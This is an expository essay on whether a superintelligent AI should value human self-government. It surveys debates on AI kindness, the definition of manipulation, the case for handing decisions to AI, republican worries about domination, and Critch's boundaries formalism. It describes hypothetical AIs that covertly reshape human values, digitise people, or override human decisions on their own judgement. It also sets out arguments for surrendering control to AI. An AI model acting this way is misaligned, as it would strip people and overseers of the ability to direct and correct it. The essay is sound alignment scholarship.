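# Human self-government as a value for AI, and the problem of defining manipulation

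## What it would mean for an AI to leave people to run their own affairs

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work, including predicting and persuading people. AI alignment is the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intended, and much of the writing in it is about how to give a superintelligence fully good values. Some writers start instead from a partial failure, in which the AI's values turn out mostly wrong. It cares mainly about things that mean nothing to people, but it also cares a little about the people who already exist. These writers ask what that small amount of care should consist of.

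The care might arise by accident. Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, suggests that training on human writing could leave an AI with roughly the concern that people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would save from extinction if doing so were safe and took few resources. A superintelligence with billions of galaxies in reach would need only a tiny fraction of its resources to save humanity. Or developers might build the care in on purpose, as a fallback, hoping that it is easier to get right than the whole of human values. Either way, somebody has to specify what the AI should do for people and what it should not do to them.

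### The argument over a little kindness

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has argued in an online debate with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that some such care is plausible. He defines "kindness" narrowly, as spending some share of one's resources on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. He estimates that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources this way, and humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed. So he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, especially when AI systems learn by imitating humans and developers reward them for seeming kind. He still worries about losing control to AI, and puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

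Soares grants that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in precisely the right way, could give people an enjoyable future, but he doubts an AI would spend it that way. It might grant people's wishes in a way that left only the most careful wishers alive and well. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that people who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship and not simply give it what it asked for. Christiano answers that ordinary people would consult the aliens, find out that they hated the proposed help, and try something else. This answer deals well with outcomes the aliens can recognise in advance as terrible. It deals less well with the case Soares then describes, where the creatures have no very consistent preferences, approve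 of each step, and end up in a state they would have rejected at the outset. The exchange did move Soares a little, from mostly expecting an AI to kill people towards expecting it to keep them alive and warp them.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out their side more fully in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI comes to value "free people getting what they want", along with a vast number of other things. They expect its other preferences to distort this one, much as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Even without that distortion, the AI could interpret the phrase in many ways, most of which would lead to outcomes people would not enjoy. It might grant every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity, or satisfy the wish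 for revenge as readily as the wish for love. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, since there are more of them. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, and they doubt that events would get even this far.

Nobody can settle the likelihoods from one example of an intelligent species, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents in our evolution and history that machine learning will not repeat. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less accidental. But both sides agree that caring about people can mean many different things, and a fallback would have to pick one.

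### Three things "leave us alone" can mean

Self-government is one candidate for a value to give an AI. Christiano remarks that attempts to respect someone's preferences often rely on ideas like autonomy and self-determination, so an AI could avoid doing something monstrous to people without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant in the same discussion asked why a power that feared getting an alien species' preferences wrong could not just leave the species alone. The appeal is that the AI would not have to know what is good for people, only which matters are theirs to decide, which sounds easier to get right.

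"Leave us alone" is ambiguous, though, and an AI could honour it in one sense while trampling it in another.

Leaving people to run their own affairs can mean not harming or invading them, which rules out killing them or taking apart their bodies, homes or planet. Nesov's first approximation to kindness, strict non-intervention in a sealed-off human world, fits this meaning. Another of the If Anyone Builds It illustrations describes an AI that cannot spare much matter for humans, so it digitises everyone's brain and puts the copies in a simulated world. It then leaves the copies alone, but digitising people was already extremely invasive.

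Leaving people to run their own affairs can also mean not steering their minds. An AI that never touches anyone might still talk them into whatever it likes. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine one that lets humanity grow and change but influences the direction, so that over time people turn into something that suits the AI. It injures no one and gives no orders, and people may be quite content, but it has still shaped their values.

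Leaving people to run their own affairs can also mean not ruling them. Suppose an AI governed humanity by the moral outlook of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, while people outgrew that outlook. Even if it did this safely and with complete candour, people would have no say in their common affairs. It is hard to specify what "not ruling" requires, because a superintelligence would set the conditions of human life even if it issued no commands. Nesov assumes that any surviving humanity will live within some kind of superintelligent governance, but argues that people's decisions could still be their own. He compares this governance to physics, which people obey in every detail without having their will coerced. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physics has no goals.

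The claim to self-government is also limited to human affairs, so it is compatible with what Nesov calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity lives well on a tiny share of the universe's resources and has no say in what happens to the rest. Even within that share, an AI that stays out of human affairs does not guarantee self-government. In the simulated world of the digitised brains, the first people to master the environment make themselves permanent dictators, and they can do so because the AI does not intervene.

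### Autonomy, influence and manipulation

The vocabulary for all this is older than AI, and an everyday case helps to keep it straight. Tonya and Irving live in the same apartment building, whose residents will soon vote on turning the shared garden into a car park. Tonya plans to vote no and Irving wants her to vote yes. (The two of them come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018); the garden is an addition.)

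Tonya's autonomy is her capacity to direct her life by her own values and reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), this requires competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires she acts on are in some sense hers. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on her desires. If Irving locks her in her flat on the day of the vote, she loses freedom, but her opinion of the car park is as much her own as it was the day before. If he instead works on her for a year until she no longer trusts her own opinions, she loses autonomy, even though she can still leave the flat to vote.

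Self-government is the same idea applied to a group, whose members settle their common affairs by their own decisions. This is the older use of "autonomy". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the Greeks applied the word mainly to self-governing cities and hardly ever to persons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this "collective autonomy" and defines it as requiring meaningful options as well as freedom from undue influence. If the landlord will pave the garden however the residents vote, they don't govern themselves, even though they have a ballot. They may also lack self-government if the vote is binding but Irving has manipulated half the building.

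Influence is the widest of these terms: any effect of one agent on another's beliefs, desires or choices, good or bad, intended or not. If Irving leaves his car across the entrance and Tonya, squeezing past it every morning, warms to the idea of a car park, he has influenced her without trying. When he does try, he has several means:

- Rational persuasion gives Tonya reasons that she can examine and reject. Irving shows her what the residents spend on street parking, and she can check the bills.
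- Coercion puts pressure on her that no reasonable person could be expected to withstand. Irving threatens to have her evicted. (Plain force, such as taking the ballot out of her hand, does not go through her will at all.)
- Deception gives her false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. Irving tells her that the garden soil is toxic.
- Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor honest reasoning and that people usually think wrong.

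The last entry is more a placeholder than a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten things Irving might try if his reasons have failed and he refuses to threaten Tonya. He could charm her into wanting to please him, nag her, exaggerate the benefits of voting yes, warn her that her friends will shun her if she votes no, or sulk until she gives in. He could make her feel guilty, play on one particular fear, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation, and several have their own names, such as guilt trip, peer pressure and gaslighting. It is not obvious what they have in common, since exaggeration is close to deception and works best when Tonya doesn't notice it, while she couldn't fail to notice nagging.

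Details can also change whether Irving seems to have manipulated Tonya. Suppose she once promised a neighbour who has difficulty walking that she would support the car park. Then she may ought to feel the guilt that Irving stirs up, and "manipulation" starts to seem the wrong word. Manipulation is hard to define partly because the word usually implies wrongdoing, so people who disagree about whether Irving behaved acceptably will tend to disagree about whether he manipulated her.

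Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle 2021) treats it as a form of power and says that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is important and difficult. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) locates it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that the field still lacks a broad theory of it. Existing accounts variously place the fault in bypassing a person's reason, in trickery and in pressure. Defining manipulation as whatever damages autonomy does not help much, because the usual definitions of autonomy already require that a person's motives not be the product of manipulation. At least one of the two terms needs a definition that does not depend on the other.

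### Where researchers on AI draw the line

The same uncertainty appears in the literature on AI. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. On this distinction, manipulation is influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", while rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Bengio and colleagues add that the distinction is contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

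Irving, for example, nags and sulks openly, so a test of awareness doesn't count his behavior as manipulative, although most people would. A test of full understanding counts too much as manipulation. Even when Irving argues honestly, he has to mention either the parking bills or the lost trees first, and Tonya is unlikely to understand fully how the order affects her. The report's glossary defines persuasion to include emotional appeals and appeals to authority as well as rational argument, so persuasion and manipulation could overlap considerably.

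Defining autonomy and manipulation is already a practical problem for AI developers. They could train a model to promote its users' autonomy or set up a monitor to catch manipulative outputs, but Bengio and colleagues note that they would first have to define the term involved. Both terms are contested, and there is no consensus definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI. Bengio and colleagues also expect measures against manipulation to interfere with uses of AI that people value, such as teaching and emotional support.

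People's goals are unsettled, and even true facts can change them, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An AI that deals with people at all will therefore alter what they want, and the problem is more acute with a superintelligence, which will often be able to foresee how. To leave people in charge of their own lives, a superintelligence would need a way to tell advice from manipulation, and nobody has yet defined the difference in a way that most researchers accept.

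## Whether human self-government is the right thing to ask for

The difficulty of defining manipulation would matter less if self-government were the wrong thing to ask of an AI, and some people think it is. Those who favour handing decisions over to AI think it asks too much, because a superintelligence would decide better than people do and people would die if its judgement were refused. Some political philosophers think it asks too little, because people are not free if they run their own lives only with a more powerful agent's permission.

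### The case for leaving decisions to people

One argument for self-government is that people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Someone fixing the values of a superintelligence in 1700 would probably have included views on slavery and on women that most people now reject. Anyone fixing them today has no way of knowing which current views people will later reject. Developers who build an AI to leave questions about values to people don't have to answer those questions first.

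They do have to answer some other questions, such as who counts as a person, how a group makes a decision, and how far one generation may bind the next. That list is shorter than a list of everything that makes a life go well, and people who keep the power to decide can also correct mistakes. But this argument treats self-government only as a means. If an AI could reliably work out what people would want after ideal reflection, their ignorance would no longer be a reason to leave the choice to them.

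The other main argument is that directing one's own life is part of living well, so it would still hold even then. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill counts individuality among the elements of well-being. He thought that a person of ordinary sense does best to live in their own way because it is their own, even if it is not the best way in itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, likewise hold that self-rule is valuable both in itself and as part of well-being and human dignity. They infer a duty to respect it, which only weightier duties can override. A violation matters more when more is at stake, so restricting someone's religion is grave, while making them stop at a red light hardly affects their autonomy.

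Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* (2009) applies this way of thinking to a superintelligent helper. A person who lives by their own strength steers their future towards what they prefer, with some understanding of how their actions lead to results. A helper steers the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave plenty of room for the person's own choices to matter, because they cannot foresee or control much. Even so, some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, and an heir with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do but little reason to do them. A superintelligent helper could go further and cut the link between a person's choices and what happens to them.

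Yudkowsky's example is about money. Suppose an AI forecasts that Tonya will earn $999,750 if it leaves her alone. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. By one way of counting, she made 99.975 percent of the money herself. But if Tonya had been going to slack off and earn nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too, and given her the whole million. Write *p* for what the AI predicts she will earn. Whenever *p* is below a million, the gift is 1,000,000 − *p*, so her total is

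*p* + (1,000,000 − *p*) = 1,000,000,

and *p* drops out. Now compare an AI that gives Tonya a flat $1,000,000 whatever she is going to do. The gift is four thousand times as large, but her total is 1,000,000 + *p*, and every dollar she earns is an extra dollar. Yudkowsky concludes that the more generous AI interferes less with her life.

An obvious objection is that Tonya's effort does seem to matter, because once the AI has handed over the $250 and left, she will end up with only $250 if she stops working. The essay's answer is that her decision and the AI's forecast of it are not independent. If she had been going to stop, the AI would have given her a different sum.

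Suppose the AI gives the flat million because it has worked out that this will bring Tonya to exactly $1,999,750, the total it wanted. The gift and the total are the same as before, but the AI has again chosen the outcome before she could. So whether an AI respects Tonya's self-direction can depend on how it reached its decision, and someone who saw only the gift could not tell. Yudkowsky accepts this difficulty. He calls the wish "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent" a real part of human morality, and says an AI would still have to respect it. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. This still requires knowing how the AI would have acted in cases that never arose.

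Yudkowsky does not want people to do everything for themselves. He wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did. He tentatively proposes that a superintelligence give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to learn and use, and otherwise not interfere. Gravity, for example, does not adjust itself to individuals. People know this, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes accordingly, instead of praying for it to spare them. Another reader doubted that the rules could stay simple. A rule such as "no one dies in an accident" refers to complicated human concepts, and whatever enforced it would need to be intelligent, so people might still be governed by a mind.

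*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) helps to specify what Tonya loses. It divides autonomy into authenticity, meaning that a person's beliefs and values are their own, and agency, meaning that the person can act on them and has options that make a practical difference. Manipulation and deception threaten authenticity, as does people gradually coming to prefer whatever a recommendation algorithm offers them. Paternalism and the loss of skill from routinely leaving decisions to machines threaten agency.

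The AI with the $250 damages Tonya's agency without changing her wishes. An AI could also shape her wishes and then faithfully carry them out, which would leave her agency intact. Prunkl argues that wishes and agency need different protections in policy, since a rule against manipulative advertising doesn't give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car. A superintelligence's values would also have to protect both, because protecting only people's power to decide would let it choose their desires for them, and protecting only their desires would let it make all their decisions.

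### Ants with human helpers

Both arguments assume that people can go on making sensible decisions with a superintelligence around. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, questions this with an analogy. Suppose ants had somehow got humans to serve their interests as the ants themselves understand them. Conitzer imagines the memoirs of seven such humans, each of whom serves the ants in a different way:

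1. The humans do only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never develop science, and when a disease strikes they have no idea what to do.
2. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters in order to release them next to the colonies and spear them. Some ants get eaten. The ants could not grasp what an anteater farm is even if someone tried to explain.
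3. The humans may study the world in their spare time, but they act for the ants only in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it.
4. The humans may only inform the ants. They manage to explain where food and predators are, but not infectious disease.
5. The humans may act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest. An antifungal is off limits, and many colonies collapse.
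6. The humans treat the ant hill as sacred and may do anything else to protect it. They fill other planets with laboratories in the ants' service, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered hills.
7. A council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and sends some of them off at close to the speed of light.

The human who may only give information and the one who may only take recognisable actions come closest to leaving the ants in charge, but in both cases ants die of something their helpers understood. So restraint allows harm, and the harm grows with the gap in ability. The analogy also raises a problem for the alternative of doing what the ants would want. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from relativistic spaceflight, since an ant able to understand the question would no longer be much like an ant. The council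 may end up following its own ideas of what is good for ants.

An AI that values self-government most closely resembles the human who guards the ant hill. Conitzer grants that some people might find this arrangement acceptable, but he objects that it devotes a universe to protecting one species on one planet. He also objects that the ants might have liked to spread to other worlds if that had required only slightly different hills. The first objection does not apply to an AI that cares about people only a little. The second applies to an AI that protects people's present way of life, but not to one that protects their power to change it.

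Unlike the ants in these stories, people can also ask for a result without understanding how to achieve it. Patients take antibiotics without knowing any biochemistry, and a colony that could say "stop whatever is killing us, and show us that it has stopped" would have got its antifungal. This narrows the gap, but the anteater farms show the risk people take when they ask for results from someone whose methods they can't follow.

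Conitzer does not claim that people will be to AI as ants are to us. He describes several more modest possibilities, including one in which people could still usefully weigh in on decisions with a lot of effort and help, though he sees little reason to be confident of it. He also sets aside whether anyone could build an AI with any of these kinds of restraint. The analogy is evidence about what would be lost through restraint if the gap between AI and people were very large, but it doesn't show how large the gap will be.

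### The case for handing decisions over

People who favour handing decisions over to AI start from that drawback. Mills (2026) summarises their reasoning in *Scoop*, a report for the news outlet Axios. They argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They say that people should likewise drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

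Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, has defended a stronger version. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay against the idea, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Conitzer observes that this is easier to accept if one believes there are facts about right and wrong, because a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover them. If there are no such facts, people have less reason to trust the conclusions it reaches.

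The argument is strong where people agree on what they want and can measure who achieves it better. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, and anybody can count them. But even then the passenger chooses the destination. Deciding what a society should aim for is mostly like choosing the destination, and accident statistics wouldn't show that an AI chooses well. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and where the consent of most of humanity would come in. Alexander would require that people first satisfy themselves about the AI, but this leaves both questions open because it matters a great deal which people have to be satisfied.

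But people can sometimes hand over a decision without reducing their self-government. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that a self-governing person may consent to someone else's guidance. Tonya can let an AI choose her medical treatment without losing any self-government, so long as she could take the decision back next time. The loss of skill that Prunkl describes is a threat because it can leave her unable to do so.

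### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached the heads of the leading AI companies in November 2026. On 25 November Mills reported that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Unnamed sources described it as the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will safely hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, rather than fight to keep control. The headline referred to "surrendering human free will", which is much broader than the view the sources described. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued in public for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

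Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei:

- In an interview with the *New York Times* in February 2026, he said that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that society would need time to adapt.
- In a CBS discussion the same month, he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
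- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans and to other AI systems.
- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on a basis derived from human values.

The remark about research is a prediction, and the one about the economy describes a possibility. The remark about life-critical cases does recommend letting AI decide, but only in those cases. Mills adds that Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

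The rivals had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Altman also said a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea".

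Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender human free will to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". His main complaint appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints a longer Axios story. He said the original report had confused surrendering free will "in some grand sense of global governance" with the "more prosaic idea" that AI systems become able to do specific tasks with more automation. He gave driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing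 software from start to finish as examples, and said that giving AI more agency was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. But he thought society might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, or to keep AI from building its own successors with too little supervision. He also accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

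Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) said it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objected that nobody had voted for building machines to replace people, an objection that would apply equally to Wang and Altman.

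Judging by their public statements, Amodei, Wang and Altman all oppose letting AI govern society. Amodei's distinction is real, since a person can consistently want an AI to drive a car but not run a country. It gets harder to apply as the tasks accumulate. An AI might dispatch ambulances, then set hospital budgets, then decide which drugs to approve. Each job is a task with a beginning and an end, but an AI that does all of them is making health policy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, which could happen without anyone formally handing over control. So the distinction also has to require that people can still take the tasks back.

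### Freedom as not having a master

Republican political philosophers have thought a lot about that condition. (The name refers to an old tradition of thought about citizenship, not the American party.) They hold that freedom is the absence of domination. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could give one at any time.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people are lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Most of those who worry about this try to make sure that the AI will be kind. Sparrow argues that kindness is not enough, in these steps:

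1. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.
2. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful agent can choose it or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the interests of those affected as they themselves judge them.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Sparrow takes this assumption from the people who worry about superintelligence, who would have no need to make it kind if they could simply stop it.
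4. So the only thing that protects people from such an AI is that it does not want to harm them.
5. People therefore live as they wish only at its pleasure. It dominates them, and they are not free, even if it never interferes.

Sparrow considers an AI that acts only in people's interests, and answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if those under it can effectively contest its use. He then considers an AI that consults people first and carries out what they decide. That is better, but citizens must also be able to stop their government, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the same point using central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates and sometimes do. It concludes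 that a formal power to override a superintelligence would be worth little if people could not use it in practice.

Sparrow also borrows Pettit's eyeball test, under which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living beside a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it hard to plan their lives while wondering how it might react.

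*Digital Domination* (2025) defends the republican view in connection with AI, but notes that some philosophers still prefer to define freedom as non-interference. On that definition, an AI that never interferes leaves people entirely free, and its power matters only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. Sparrow thinks this underrates what it is like to depend on someone's goodwill, as many employees and women do. But their bosses and partners do sometimes interfere, so their experience can't show that power would still be objectionable if its holder were certain never to use it.

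A more direct reply is that a reliable constraint in the AI's own values removes the arbitrariness. If an AI is built so that it will always leave people to govern themselves, they do not depend on its whims. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He distinguishes an AI that will never want to act against people from one whose design makes it unable to want to. The first still dominates people, because it could act against them if it wanted to. People would keep their freedom under the second, but he doubts that anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a being with such a limit would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of people's interests, which might differ from their own.

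The reply does better than Sparrow allows in one respect and worse in another. An AI that values self-government does not need a fixed idea of people's interests, because the value directs it to their own judgements, which weakens his worry about a frozen mistake. But it would still need an idea of which matters are people's own affairs, and they could not overrule it on that. There is also little difference between "never will" and "cannot" for a machine whose motives come from its design. It may be more useful to ask how the constraint got there. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Pettit's contrast between people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them and people who are more or less invulnerable to it. A constraint that people wrote, can inspect and can repair resembles a constitution. If an AI instead had the small, accidental care for humans that some writers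 hope for, people would be lucky that something powerful happened to like them, even if it treated them well for ever.

One might also object that Sparrow's only remedy is not to build such an AI. He accepts this, and concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people need to reconsider doing it at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but the benefits would have to be spectacular and everyone should see the prospect as a threat. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion without relying on republican theory. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids handing over control and isn't at least as bad as doing so. He also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes to keep people in control by monitoring AI systems and keeping well-behaved ones ahead of badly behaved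 ones, but who thinks this will fail on the current path.

Sparrow may well be right that the safest way to stay free is not to create a master, and the argument isn't refuted by its unwelcome conclusion. But it helps little in choosing what the AI should value if somebody builds one anyway. A superintelligence that leaves people alone and one that runs their lives can both interfere at will, so both dominate, yet most people would strongly prefer one to the other. Self-government is a second-best aim for that situation. Sparrow shows that it falls short of full freedom, but not that anything better would be available.

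### When people choose a disaster

These views differ most clearly when people are about to make a terrible decision freely. Suppose the residents of Tonya's building have a new plan to dig a car park underneath it. A superintelligent AI tells them, truthfully and clearly, that the digging will make the building collapse within ten years. They understand the warning, nobody has manipulated them, and they vote for the car park anyway. Tonya, who voted against it, asks the AI to stop them.

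Someone who supports self-government because people don't know what they want in the long run has a reason to grant her request, since residents who die can't change their minds later. On this view, the AI should let people make mistakes they can undo and be much more careful about permanent ones. Someone who values self-direction for its own sake will be slower to agree. Mill thought a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. The residents have been warned, but Tonya voted no, the building has children in it, and Mill never thought freedom included a right to harm other people. Laitinen and Sahlgren could likewise say that the duty to protect those lives outweighs the duty to respect the vote.

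Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI might establish a general rule, known to everyone beforehand, that occupied buildings do not collapse, instead of waiting for the result of the vote and then quietly jamming the excavators. The residents would plan around this rule as they plan around gravity. They could no longer choose this particular disaster, but they would keep control of everything else. It is hard to decide where to stop adding such rules, because an AI that added one for every serious danger would soon have decided most of what matters in people's lives.

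For those who favour a full handover, the case is easy: the AI should stop the digging whether or not Tonya asks, because it knows better and lives are at stake. Under a full handover, it would probably have planned the parking in the first place. Amodei's published position is harder to apply. His statement that self-determination should not give way to security suggests that the AI may design a safer car park but must let the vote stand. His February remark about life-critical cases suggests that the AI need not let the vote stand, unless the remark applies only to carrying out tasks that people have already chosen.

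A republican would ask who authorised the AI to step in and whether the residents could reverse it. If they had earlier adopted a building code, appointed the AI to enforce it, and kept a real power to amend the code or dismiss the AI, then stopping the excavation would not dominate them. If the AI decides on its own judgement, it acts as their master even when it stands back, because they are then digging by its permission. Sparrow would say that the residents could never have a real power to dismiss a superintelligence. His advice applies before anyone builds the AI, so it does not tell an existing one whether to save the building.

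## Strict non-interference and boundaries around people

The simplest way for an AI to leave people's affairs to them is not to interfere. If an AI never affected anyone, its makers would not need to define the difference between advice and manipulation. Vladimir Nesov and the AI researcher Andrew Critch have both tried to define this goal using rules about contact between people and the outside world.

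### A closed process left to run

Nesov calls the value he has in mind "pseudokindness". His first approximation to it is strict non-intervention, in which a superintelligence treats people and their surroundings as a single closed computation, gives it some computing power and lets it run indefinitely. Since nothing enters from outside, nothing outside can steer anyone. Nesov thinks this would use far fewer of the superintelligence's resources than leaving the Earth intact. A planet behind a wall would illustrate the idea just as well, without digitising anyone.

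Most proposals for an AI's values use the language of preferences and optimisation. Nesov thinks this is the wrong frame for pseudokindness because it directs attention to ways of intervening. If an AI's goal is to satisfy Tonya's preferences, every unsatisfied preference is a reason to intervene in her life. Pseudokindness is about offering people acceptable options without manipulating them. It could be translated back into preferences, but the result would look strange to anyone who starts from preferences, because the AI would have to rank a middling life that Tonya arranged for herself above a better one that it arranged for her.

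Staying out would also prevent the AI from shaping Tonya's wishes and then granting them. But people may want some contact with the outside, if only to ask for help. Nesov therefore treats non-intervention as a starting point and looks to the theory of boundaries for a way to tell which contacts are acceptable.

### Critch's boundaries

Critch developed that theory in a series of essays in 2022. *«Boundaries», Part 1* defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, and whose existence doesn't depend only on the system's own opinion. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. He first wanted the concept for bargaining theory. What people will accept in a negotiation depends on what they can fall back on if it fails, and a fallback is useful only if the other side can't attack it. For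 many people, the fallback is to go home and do their own thing.

*«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Observers can only infer preferences from behaviour, but they can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information crosses it. An AI and a person with very different values might therefore agree on where the person's boundary is.

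The formal version is in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It divides the state of the world at each moment *t* into four parts, which for Tonya would be roughly these:

- *V*, the "viscera", is everything inside her, including her thoughts and memories.
- *A*, the active boundary, is the part of her boundary that her inside mostly controls, such as her speech and movements.
- *P*, the passive boundary, is the part that her surroundings mostly control, such as the light on her retinas and the sound at her eardrums.
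- *E* is the rest of the world, including Irving.

*A* and *P* together form an approximate Markov blanket. This is a term from statistics for a set of variables that screens one part of a system from another, so that all influence between them passes through the set. The blanket around a real person leaks, and Critch measures the inward leakage, which he calls infiltration, as

Infil = Agg over *t* of I( *V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ ).

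Here I stands for conditional mutual information, measured in bits, and Agg combines the values for different moments, for instance by taking their average or maximum. An observer who knows everything about what is inside Tonya, her actions and what is reaching her senses could try to predict what she will think and do a moment later. Infiltration is the amount by which the prediction would improve if the observer also knew the state of the rest of the world. If it would not improve, the world is affecting Tonya only through her senses. A matching measure, exfiltration, covers information that leaves her other than through her actions, as it would if someone read her mind.

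Suppose Irving tosses a fair coin to decide whether Tonya will support the car park or oppose it. He writes the result on a card and shows it to her, and she is so suggestible that she adopts whatever view is on the card. An observer who knows what is on her retinas can already predict her opinion, so learning how the coin landed adds nothing, and infiltration is 0 bits. Now suppose Irving instead uses a device that acts directly on her brain, and her eyes and ears receive the same signals whichever way the coin lands. The observer can only guess her opinion, but would know it after learning the result of the toss, so infiltration is 1 bit.

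Critch describes a living system by a decision rule, which takes the system's current inside, actions and perceptions and gives the probabilities of its next inside and actions. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. So when infiltration is low, Tonya's next step depends on Tonya and on what she perceives, which is at least part of what people mean by autonomy. Critch draws the comparison with autonomy himself, and cites the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on people, as a guide to how science, a highly intelligent non-human institution, should treat human beings.

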